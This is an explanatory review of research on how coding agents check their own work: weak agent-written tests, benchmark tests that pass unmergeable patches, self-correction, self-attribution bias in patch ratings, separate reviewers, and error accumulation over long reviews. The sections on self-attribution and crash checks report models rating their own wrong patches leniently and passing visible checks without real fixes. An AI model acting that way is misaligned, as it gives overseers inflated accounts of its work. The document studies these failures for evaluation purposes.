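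Much of what agents write in test files doesn't check results against an expected value. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined test files that five models wrote while fixing issues from SWE-bench Verified. All five wrote more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. When Claude Opus 4.5 solved an issue and wrote tests for it, those tests averaged about 20 prints and five assertions. A printed value shows what the code does, but the model still has to judge whether the value is right, and a wrong value it overlooks won't make the test fail.

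### Training a model to write better tests

In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to test its own code more accurately. The model writes a program for a competition problem, then writes test inputs with expected outputs. A Python interpreter runs the program on those inputs and returns the results, and the model revises the program. This repeats until the program passes or the model reaches the turn limit.

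The training used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Each of the 11,151 training problems came with a known correct solution. The reward for a round of tests was

test reward = generated tests that the known solution passes / all generated tests

A test with a wrong expected value failed on the known solution and lowered the reward. The training software also ran the model's program only on tests that the known solution had passed, so a bad test could not produce misleading feedback. The reward for each revision was the increase in the share of the problem's official tests that the program passed.

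During training, the share of correct tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. On LiveCodeBench, another set of competition problems, the model solved 36.9% at the first turn and 42.4% by turn 19, although training had allowed only three turns. Its revisions corrected 10.56% of the initially wrong solutions and broke 0.18% of the initially correct ones.

Rewarding the tests separately may have contributed little to this. With a different base model, most of the gain came from the loop of testing and revising. Training on single answers scored 33.9%, while the loop scored 37.5% with a reward only for the final result and 38.0% with separate rewards for tests and revisions.

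ReVeal also relies on known answers during training. In use it has none, and it treats every test it writes as valid. If 10% of the expected values are wrong and the errors are independent, a set of five tests is entirely right only 59% of the time. A wrong test can lead the model to change a correct program, or let a faulty program through if both contain the same mistake. The test reward gives an easy test as much credit as one that exposes a fault, though ReVeal partly offsets this by also crediting each round of tests with the improvement in the next revision. Many functions in a real codebase lack the precise statement of required output that competition problems provide, so it is uncertain how far the gains would carry over to a long review.

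### Tests that a project already has

Tests that people wrote earlier don't reflect the agent's misunderstandings, but they may not run the code the agent changed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents changed in Java pull requests and 27.0% in Python ones. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed lines, so a passing result gives no evidence about what those lines compute.

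SWE-bench Verified avoids this gap because its tests target the issue that each patch should fix, but wrong patches still pass. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches from the benchmark, written by GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of them Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR estimates that they would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistent human reviews.

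For that adjustment, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval therefore scores 50%. After the adjustment, scores under maintainer review were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than scores under the benchmark's tests, compared with 34.9 points before it. Dividing by 0.68 assumes that inconsistent reviewing lowers approval of human and AI patches in the same proportion.

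Some of the patches in the half that maintainers would not merge do work. Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch failed to fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could expose the first two problems but not poor quality. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

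METR also applied a looser standard that counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that level. The models still scored about half as high as they did on the tests, so a lack of final polish probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use.

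### Crash checks

A crash check runs the program on an input that used to crash it. A patch that stops the crash will pass even if it gives the wrong result, for example by disabling the feature. Similarly, a ported game simulator may run a thousand battles without crashing and still get the winner wrong in some of them.

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) tested an agent on 112 security-related bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. The agent received a description of each bug and the faulty code, and wrote a patch. The researchers rebuilt the patched program, ran the crashing input ten times, and ran the project's existing tests. They then ran the tests that the project's developers had added with the real fix. The agent never saw those added tests.

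| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' new tests. The existing tests were an even weaker check. Sonnet 4.0 failed to stop the crash in 25 cases but failed the existing tests in only three, so at least 22 of its patches passed the existing tests while the program still crashed.

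One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed. PHP added the numeric codes for the types of the two arguments and treated both as strings if the sum was high enough, which it was for a number and an array. The developers replaced this faulty condition. A more defensive patch would keep the condition and raise an error if either argument was not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but the defensive patch rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the string to a number. The developers' new test checks that call.

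Sonnet 4.0 stopped the crash in 43 of the 62 Go bugs when it didn't have the triggering code used to check for crashes, and in 59 when it did. The number of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. An agent that repairs code until a visible check passes may likewise improve far more on that check than on other tests.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of the developers' tests may also be incomplete or too narrow, so a patch that fails one is not necessarily wrong. The study's sample favours well-maintained projects, and small differences between single runs may be noise.

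### Whether agents run the checks they have

Agents differ widely in how often they choose to test their work. Chen and colleagues found that, on the same 500 issues, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% and MiniMax M2 for 98.6%. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues and MiniMax M2 61.0%, a gap that reflects other differences between the models as well as their testing habits.

The researchers therefore also changed the instructions for individual models. When told to write tests, GPT-5.2 did so for nearly every issue but solved the same number as before, 359. It solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. When told not to write new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved nine fewer. The agents could still run existing tests and short commands. None of these changes in total was statistically significant, but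 with one run per condition the study could not rule out a moderate loss. A small effect would be expected if agents' tests often repeat the agents' own assumptions, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

Kiro's agents can run static analysis by calling a diagnostics tool, which returns the errors a developer would see underlined in the editor. In data from about 1.5 million conversations between January and June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called it at least once in 2.74% of coding conversations and Opus 4.6 in 22.26%, the lowest and highest rates among seven Claude models. Newer models did not always call it more often. The rate rose to 13.89% for Sonnet 4.6 but fell to about 10% for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. These figures don't include compiler runs from the command line.

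A harness can prevent an agent from finishing until it has resolved the errors that analysers report. Kiro's post cites experiments in which acceptance of incorrect code fell from about 90% to about 8% under this rule. The post does not describe the experiments or define "incorrect", and the rule cannot stop errors that the analysers miss.

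## Whether a model judges its own code more leniently

In a long review, a coding agent often judges functions it wrote itself, and it passes some that are wrong. It may be too lenient towards its own work, but three other causes can produce the same error, and each needs a different remedy.

Suppose an agent ported the healing function, replaced JavaScript's `|| 0.5` with Rust's `unwrap_or(0.5)`, and now approves the port in review. It may not know that `||` also replaces zero. Rereading the code won't reveal this, but checking JavaScript's documentation or running the original function with a fraction of zero will. Or the agent may know the rule but not think about zero, and then asking it what both versions return for a fraction of zero is enough.

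The agent may also detect the difference but judge it more leniently because the code appears in the conversation as its own earlier answer. In that case, the harness can show the function to the model in a new session. Finally, a second model may also approve the port because both models learned the same wrong rule. Finding the fault then requires a reviewer that makes different errors, or evidence that doesn't come from a model.

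OpenAI found lower recall on model-written code, but the gap alone does not show which of these causes explains it.

### Early work on self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) tested whether a model can improve an answer without outside information. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again using that review. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two.

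Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to the use of correct answers during the test. The software stopped the loop as soon as the model answered correctly, so the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-4's score rose to 97.5% under that rule, but the rule can't be applied without an answer key.

Leniency doesn't explain these losses, since a lenient model would keep its wrong answers rather than abandon right ones. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right one wrong than a wrong one right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. The size of the loss also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5 points after one round when asked to report serious problems, and half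 a point when asked to verify the answer and explain.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared having a model repair its own programs with using the same number of attempts to write new ones. When a program failed a test, the model received the error message, explained the fault and rewrote the program. On a set of Python programming challenges, GPT-4 did about 5% better with ten initial programs and one repair of each than with 20 new programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it did about 3% worse than with 22 new programs.

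GPT-4 often could not work out what was wrong with its programs, and this seems to have limited its repairs. When human programmers explained the faults, the share of its repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. The programs had already failed a test, so GPT-4 had little room to judge them leniently.

These results come from models that answered without long reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and can notice and correct mistakes as they do. Training can also make revision less harmful. The trained model in the ReVeal study rarely broke a correct solution, though it had test results, which Huang and colleagues' models lacked. GPT-4's losses from revision in 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 model revises its work.

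It is less clear whether reasoning stops a model from treating its own errors differently from other people's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how 14 open-source, non-reasoning models handle an error in their own output with how they handle the identical error when a user presents it. The average "blind spot" rate was 64.5%, as Song (2026) reports in *Cross-Context Review*. More direct evidence on reasoning models comes from an experiment in which researchers changed where a model's patch appeared in the conversation.

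### The same patch in different places

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-bench issues that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to solve. A model wrote one patch per issue, and the benchmark's tests determined which patches were correct. A model then rated each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale.

In the baseline format, a user presented the patch in a new conversation. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one response. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared as the model's earlier answer, and the user then asked for a rating. If a model rates the same patch differently in two formats, code quality can't explain the difference.

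The researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from wrong ones. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose two correct patches get ratings of 9 and 8, and two wrong ones get 8 and 6. Of the four possible pairs, the correct patch is rated higher in three and tied in one, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. If a change of format adds one point to every rating, the AUROC stays the same. If it adds a point only to the wrong patches, they score 9 and 7, and the AUROC drops to 2.5/4, or 0.625. But if the harness uses a fixed pass mark of 9, even adding a point to every rating lets one of the wrong patches through.

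Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 for the comparison condition, 0.89 for the same-turn format and 0.92 for the previous-turn format. An AUROC of 0.89 means that the model rates a wrong patch above a correct one in about 11% of pairs, counting ties as half. The separation worsened because ratings of wrong patches rose more than ratings of correct ones.

The researchers describe the 0.99 in two ways. In one passage they call it a baseline for a model rating its own patches, but elsewhere they give it as the result of Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches. Their forum post, *Self-Attribution Bias*, also gives 0.99 as the figure for code from another source. In the data they plot, the two lower figures come from GPT-5 rating patches it wrote. If the 0.99 came from Sonnet 4, then the 0.99 and the 0.89 differ both in which model rated the patches and in whether that model wrote them,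 and Sonnet 4 may have been better at rating these patches.

Another comparison in the study avoids this problem by measuring how much the same model's ratings rose from the baseline format to the previous-turn format. Models rated their own patches and each other's in both formats. Ratings rose mainly when a model rated its own patch, and rose much less or not at all for other models' patches. According to the discussion under the forum post, models showed minimal leniency towards their own patches in the baseline format. So the leniency depended mostly on where the patch appeared in the conversation, and starting a new conversation removed most of it.

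The cause within the model is unknown. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the process that led up to the patch and how much from having the patch in the context twice, a question one reader of the post raised.

An AUROC of 0.99 also suggests that most of the wrong patches were easy to recognise. Khullar and colleagues counted every patch that passed the benchmark's tests as correct, so their figures leave out errors that the tests didn't catch, the kind that Shen and colleagues' reviewers often missed.

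Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect. The researchers showed the model the patch in a new conversation and told it that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. A model's average ratings under these conditions typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget didn't consistently reduce its bias. In both tests, models rated the security risk of deliberately insecure patches, so the results only suggest what would happen with ordinary correctness ratings.

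A long review loop differs from all three formats. By the time an agent reviews a function it wrote hours earlier, compaction may have removed its original answer, so it sees the code only as the output of a file-reading tool. The context may still contain a summary in which the agent described the function as finished. Khullar and colleagues did not test long sessions or compaction, so the size of the bias there is unknown.

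### Open and pointed questions

A model can also miss an error in its own code because the review request doesn't mention the situation that triggers it. KatanaLarp (2026), in *The Bug That Shipped*, had five models write code for ten tasks in which a common mistake causes failures in production. The models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, all used extended reasoning and reviewed their code in the same session. Over more than 3,000 trials, they identified 13% of the critical deployment failures when given an open request for a review. When asked what would happen in the situation that causes the failure, they identified it every time.

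One task was to write a function that retries failed requests to another service. The models made it wait one second, then two, then four, which is normal practice. But every client waits the same amount of time, so thousands of clients that failed together retry together and overload the service again. Adding a random variation to the waiting time prevents this. In open review, Opus 4.6 raised the problem in 4% of trials and Codex-5.3 in 63%.

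Another task was a scheduler that runs jobs at set times. If a company runs two copies of the program, both copies send every email and process every payment. Four of the five models never mentioned this problem in open review, and the fifth mentioned it in 8% of trials. All five described the duplicate emails and payments when asked about running two copies.

This experiment is one author's unreviewed work, and its design can't show whether the models were lenient or inattentive. KatanaLarp argues that context isn't the problem, because the reviews ran in the same session that produced the code. That rules out a lack of information about the task, but Khullar and colleagues found inflated ratings when models reviewed code in the same session. To isolate leniency, the experiment would have needed to ask the same open question about the same code in a new session.

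The pattern of misses points mainly to inattention rather than leniency. Opus 4.6 raised thread-safety problems in its own code in 99% of trials but the retry problem in only 4%, and general leniency should have lowered both rates. The models reliably caught wrong logic and missing error handling, and did worst on failures that depend on how many copies of a program run or how many clients use it.

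Part of the gap may come from missing requirements. A retry function without random waiting times works well in a program with ten users, and the request did not specify a thousand. Whether the omission is a defect depends on the number of users, which only the pointed question included.

In one case, a function used `fetchall()` to export a database table, which loaded every row into memory at once. In open review, a model praised the code for streaming the rows. The model had considered memory use but described the code incorrectly, which could reflect leniency or careless reading.

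The perfect score on pointed questions also needs a control with correct code. A question about 1,000 simultaneous clients already contains most of the finding, and a model might describe a failure just as readily if the code handled that case. KatanaLarp reports no false rejection rate for pointed questions, and leading questions could well produce more of the invented failures that Jin and Chen found.

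Telling a model that a bug is present doesn't help much if it can't diagnose the bug. A blog summary of *VIBEPASS*, a benchmark on finding faults in model-written code, reports how well models diagnosed bugs after first judging the code and then being told that it contained a bug. Their average diagnostic score was 71.2% where their initial judgement had been right and 33.6% where it had been wrong. If inattention had been the main cause of the wrong judgements, the hint should have closed most of that gap.

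When code is ported between languages, someone can write many of the pointed questions in advance, because the differences between the two languages are largely known. For each function, a harness could prompt the model to state what both versions return for zero, a negative half and a missing value. These questions find only the kinds of error their writer anticipated, and each one uses more tokens on every function.

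### Separate reviewers

The simplest separate reviewer is the same model in a fresh context. Song's *Cross-Context Review* tested this on ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), added models from other developers as reviewers. The table gives averages over repeated reviews.

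| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Opus 4.6, second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Opus 4.6, new session with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.6, new session without the request | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4, without the request | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

A review in a new session did significantly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review there (a difference of 1.5 points in F1, p = 0.26). In the first version of the paper, Song had also claimed a clear advantage over the single review, based on the first of three runs. Song later excluded one same-session run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

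The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Khullar and colleagues. Song's reviewers listed defects, while the models in *Self-Attribution Bias* gave a score, and scoring may leave more room for leniency. Song also planted the errors in separate sessions after the original work was written, so the same-session reviewer saw an altered version of its work rather than mistakes it had made in that conversation.

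Song's evidence is weak in other ways. The work has a single author and hasn't been peer-reviewed, and the records of the Opus reviews contain no raw model output. The software that matched findings to planted errors compared keywords with Korean descriptions, although many of the new-session reviews were in English. It also counted real defects that Song hadn't planted as false alarms, so precision may be higher than the table shows.

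*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports a test that changed only the observer, the model that checks the work. In the system tested, a commercial AI business analyst called Leni, Claude Opus 4.6 edited spreadsheets and LibreOffice recalculated every formula. The observer, a small model with special training, then compared the new values with the task and flagged discrepancies, which Opus tried to repair.

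On 397 spreadsheet tasks, the small model flagged eight results, all of them wrong, and Opus repaired six. When Opus compared the values itself, the number of rescued tasks fell to two. Dastidar attributes the drop to the generating model's tendency to rationalise its own cells.

The drop could have other causes. The small model was trained in exactly this comparison, so it may have won because of that training rather than its independence. Dastidar acknowledges that the study did not test a general frontier model from another provider that had not written the spreadsheet, which would distinguish between these explanations. The ablation (a test that changes one component of a system) was run only once, and a difference of four tasks among 400 could be chance. Dastidar is also the founder and chief executive of the company that sells Leni.

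Even in the better condition, the separate observer flagged only eight of the 40 wrong spreadsheets, a recall of 20%, although it was working from correctly recalculated values.

### Errors that models share

A second model is most useful where its errors differ from those of the model that wrote the code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This measure excludes agreement on right answers, which accurate models reach anyway. Song reports that the rate was about 60% on one leaderboard. If the questions had four options and each model picked among the three wrong ones at random, the rate would be 33%.

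Kim and colleagues found that errors were substantially more correlated among models that were individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. Better models may therefore give less independent second opinions. In a fixed list of options, some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, which leads accurate models to the same mistake. A code reviewer has no such list, so the study is limited as evidence about code review.

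Song measured the overlap between pairs of reviews on the planted errors by dividing the findings common to both by all the findings that either made. The overlap averaged 52% for two Opus reviews in new sessions and was between 37% and 46% for an Opus review and a review by another developer's model. The other developers' models found somewhat different errors, though the lower overlap could partly come from how many findings each reviewer makes.

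In one pairing, Opus found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85, or 56.7%. If the two had missed errors independently, the expected share would be

combined recall = a + b − a·b

where a and b are the recalls of the two reviewers. Here that gives 0.373 + 0.427 − 0.159 = 0.641, or about 96 errors. The pair found 11 fewer than that. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors, but 69% of those that Opus had missed. Some errors were probably hard for both models, so anyone who multiplies two miss rates to estimate what remains will get too low a number.

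Two Opus reviews together found 64 errors, or 42.7%, significantly fewer than the mixed pair. But on the 29 artifacts with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, not significantly fewer than the mixed pair's 82. The mixed pair's advantage over two Opus reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer on this material, rather than from combining models from two developers.

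A different model isn't necessarily a better reviewer. Given the original request, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had an F1 of 24.0%, lower than Opus in every condition except the repeated review and the new session with the request. On the ten code artifacts alone, Opus scored 40.7% in a new session, and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% with the same prompt. Models from other developers also reported that features and tools didn't exist when they were just unfamiliar to the model. Such claims made up about 7% of their false alarms, according to a keyword count that Song did not validate.

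Models from one developer can also struggle with the same bug. In Latitude's *Benchmarking frontier models as coding agents*, models had to fix a bug without running tests. A function that should have responded to an event only once responded twice, because a nested event triggered it while the outer event was still working through an old copy of the list of functions to call. Two GPT-5.6 models each solved it in all 13 trials. Claude Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 solved it in five, four and three trials, respectively.

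Latitude, a software vendor, chose this bug for extra trials because it was the only one in that part of the benchmark that any model had failed on. The trials therefore show that models from different developers can differ greatly, but not how often they do. The Claude models also succeeded in some trials, so another attempt by the same model could have helped.

### What a fresh context removes

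A fresh context removes the conversation in which the model wrote the function, so the code no longer appears as the model's own answer, alongside the reasons it gave for writing it that way. Khullar and colleagues consider the leniency they found relatively easy to avoid this way. A new session also gives the reviewer less to read. Song puts a typical writing session at more than 50,000 tokens and the finished artifact at about 5,000.

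A new session leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. A model that mistakes `||` for an operator that replaces only missing values will make that mistake in every session. Song's overlap figures fit this. Opus reviews in new sessions shared 60% of their findings with Opus reviews in the original session, about as much as repeated reviews of either kind shared among themselves, so changing the session had little effect on which errors the model found. A new session also doesn't direct the model to a case it would otherwise ignore, unless the new prompt mentions that case.

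Some of the earlier reasoning also remains in the files. If the agent left a comment that the Rust function matches the original, or a test with a wrong expected value, the new reviewer will read it. A harness can leave them out of what the reviewer is first shown, but the reviewer will usually find them when it searches the repository.

A fresh context can also remove information that the reviewer needs, such as a user's remark that one effect in the game passes a fraction of zero. Song tested whether reviewers from other developers do better without the original request. Without it, F1 rose by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance, so they give little reason to withhold requirements. In a port, the new session should at least include the JavaScript original.

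## How accuracy changes as the review gets longer

Even a reviewer whose accuracy never falls will make mistakes in a long review. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of judging each function correctly, and its errors are independent. In 1,000 functions it will make 10 errors on average, and the probability that it makes none is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If 100 of the functions are incorrect and the error rate is the same for correct and incorrect code, the agent will on average miss one defect and raise nine false alarms.

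This calculation assumes that the agent judges function 900 as accurately as function 9. Accuracy fell in several experiments on long tasks, but most of them used simpler material than code.

### Errors that add up and errors that spread

For most functions in a review, a wrong verdict on one doesn't change the correct verdict on the next, so the errors only add up. In a chain of dependent steps, each step uses the result of the one before, and a single error spoils the rest. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive how long such a chain can be. If each step is correct with probability p, errors are independent and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance of a flawless chain falls to s after H steps, where

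H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table gives the results for both kinds of task.

| Accuracy per item | Expected errors in 1,000 independent items | Chance of no error in 1,000 items | Length at which a dependent chain has a 50% chance of being flawless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | practically zero | 14 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.00004 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.37 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 0.90 | about 6,930 |

Some parts of a code review also depend on earlier parts. If the agent breaks a shared helper while repairing function 40, every later function that calls the helper will behave differently. If it writes a false rule about JavaScript in its notes, it may apply that rule to hundreds of functions. Each update to its progress record also depends on the previous one, unless a program keeps the record.

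If accuracy changes during the review, the expected number of errors is the sum of the error probabilities for each function. For example, if the error rate rises steadily from 1% at the first function to 5% at the last, the agent will make about 30 errors in 1,000 functions, 20 of them in the second half. Someone who measured its accuracy on only the first 50 functions would expect about 11 errors in all 1,000.

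### Earlier mistakes in the context

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had the plan and all the facts it needed, so it could only fail by carrying out a simple step incorrectly.

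All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so this decline is not just the result of one early mistake carried forward.

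The decline could come from the length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this effect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, and it did so in the largest models too. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. They suggest that it arises because models learn to produce likely continuations, and another error is a likely continuation of a history full of errors.

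Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the text. The software also removes the thinking from earlier turns, which may let the model work on each turn afresh. The injected-error test covered only one family of thinking models.

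Telling models to recheck their previous total before each step worked less well. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better at first, but the rechecking used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then dropped sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck.

Each step in a running total depends on the one before it, while most verdicts on functions are independent, so the rate of decline doesn't carry over to code review. Self-conditioning could, because an agent that has passed 30 functions after a superficial look has a context full of short approvals and may treat the next function the same way. Sinha and colleagues did not test this, but they examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, for example when an agent kept repeating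 an action that hadn't worked. They acknowledge that such classifications are subjective. Most current coding agents think before they answer, which may protect them from self-conditioning.

### The number of items and the length of the text

A developer can also paste many functions into one prompt and ask which are wrong. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested this kind of prompt with simpler items. Sixteen models worked on eight tasks, such as counting the positive reviews or odd numbers in a list. The researchers kept only items that every model had answered correctly when given them one at a time. They put between two and 2,000 items in a prompt and counted a run as successful only if the final total was exactly right.

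Success rates fell slightly with about 20 to 100 items and noticeably with more than 200. With 1,000 or more items, no model succeeded in more than 40% of runs, and with 2,000, every model succeeded in less than 20%.

Much of this collapse could come from small errors accumulating over more items. A model with a constant accuracy of 99.92% per item would get every item right in 85% of runs with 200 items, but in only 20% of runs with 2,000. To see the individual errors, the researchers had the cheaper and open-weight models list an answer for each item before giving the total. In runs with at least one wrong item, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 5.5 wrong items and Grok 4 Fast averaged 117. An error rate of 0.08% would produce only one or two wrong items in 2,000, so Grok 4 Fast's accuracy per item must have fallen a long way. Models also made mistakes when adding up correct answers, and at 2,000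 items nearly 30% of runs produced output that the software couldn't read. If a program records a reviewer's verdicts one by one, the reviewer doesn't have to add them up.

More items usually mean more text, so Chen and colleagues varied the two separately. They added irrelevant sentences to each item, which raised the average item length from 136 tokens to 326. Success rates barely changed when the number of items stayed the same. They also compared sets of long and short items. Across all runs, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with prompt length. Among runs with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero and never statistically significant.

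The added text was the same few sentences about grass and sky each time, which a model can easily ignore, whereas it has to understand all of a long function. The result therefore doesn't show that long functions are as easy to review as short ones, but it does suggest limiting the number of functions in a batch as well as the number of tokens.

Judging several things together can also change the standard a model applies. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judging the criteria of a marking scheme one at a time with judging them all in one call. The single call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, became more likely to mark a criterion as met, especially in the first and middle parts of the list. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed less. If the same effect occurred in code review, a small model that checked several functions in one call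 would accept more faulty ones.

### Which parts of the work get worse

A single success rate doesn't show whether the model misjudges the current item, forgets earlier ones or loses its place. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored these separately in an artificial ledger of 400 records, each with a four-character code and two numbers. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed, copy the code and add the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. The main experiment ran Qwen3-8B 20 times with thinking turned off, and Serval repeated the experiment on a second machine.

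Accuracy on the current record stayed roughly level. The error rate was between 0.37% and 0.49% in every part of the task, though the statistical uncertainty is large enough that it could have doubled in the second half. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The model got worse at recognizing duplicates, and its error rate rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. It missed 20 of 80 repeats that came 150 steps after the original. It also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in the first halves of all the runs combined and 39 times in the second halves. Larger Qwen3 models made far fewer of these errors.

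The results probably differ from Sinha and colleagues' because the tasks differ. Their running total required the model to look up a value and add it to its previous answer at every turn, whereas each of Serval's sums used only the two numbers in front of the model. Judging a self-contained function is more like doing one of Serval's sums. Noticing that function 700 contradicts something in function 40 is more like recognising a duplicate from hundreds of steps earlier, and that ability did get worse.

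The counter was reliable only while nothing else entered the conversation. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, while the effect on the current record was too small to detect. In another test, Serval raised the counter in one of the model's answers by 10, and all 20 runs continued from the wrong value. Coding agents constantly receive tool output, so an agent that keeps its place in the list by memory may make similar errors.

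Serval then added a line with the exact count before each record. In 200-step runs with the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without this line and in none with it. A neutral line of the same length didn't help. The experiment supplied the correct count from outside the model, much as a script does when it gives an agent the next function to review.

### Evidence from code

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier verdicts change its later ones and, unlike the experiments described so far, used code. Twelve models judged whether pieces of code were ready for production. Each piece appeared either in a new conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 other judgements, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. Temkit ran the same test on forum comments and meals. The effect was largest for code, where the most common answer changed in 29% of the comparisons,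 compared with 15% overall. Verdicts the model was unsure about in a new conversation shifted about twice as much as those it was sure about.

The shift was the same size after five judgements as after 50. If this held for a longer review, the judgements of functions 9 and 900 would differ by the same amount from those the agent would make if it reviewed each function alone.

The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit describes it as a drift towards "no", which would mean more rejected code. But the paper's score is the probability of the target answer after the earlier judgements minus its baseline probability. When the earlier answers are mostly "no", the target is "no", so the reported score of −0.113 means that "no" became less likely. A separate measurement on the code items supports this reading, because earlier judgements of both kinds made "yes" more likely in GPT-4.1 Nano and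 Llama 3.2 3B. The study is therefore better evidence that a run of verdicts affects the next one than that it makes a reviewer stricter.

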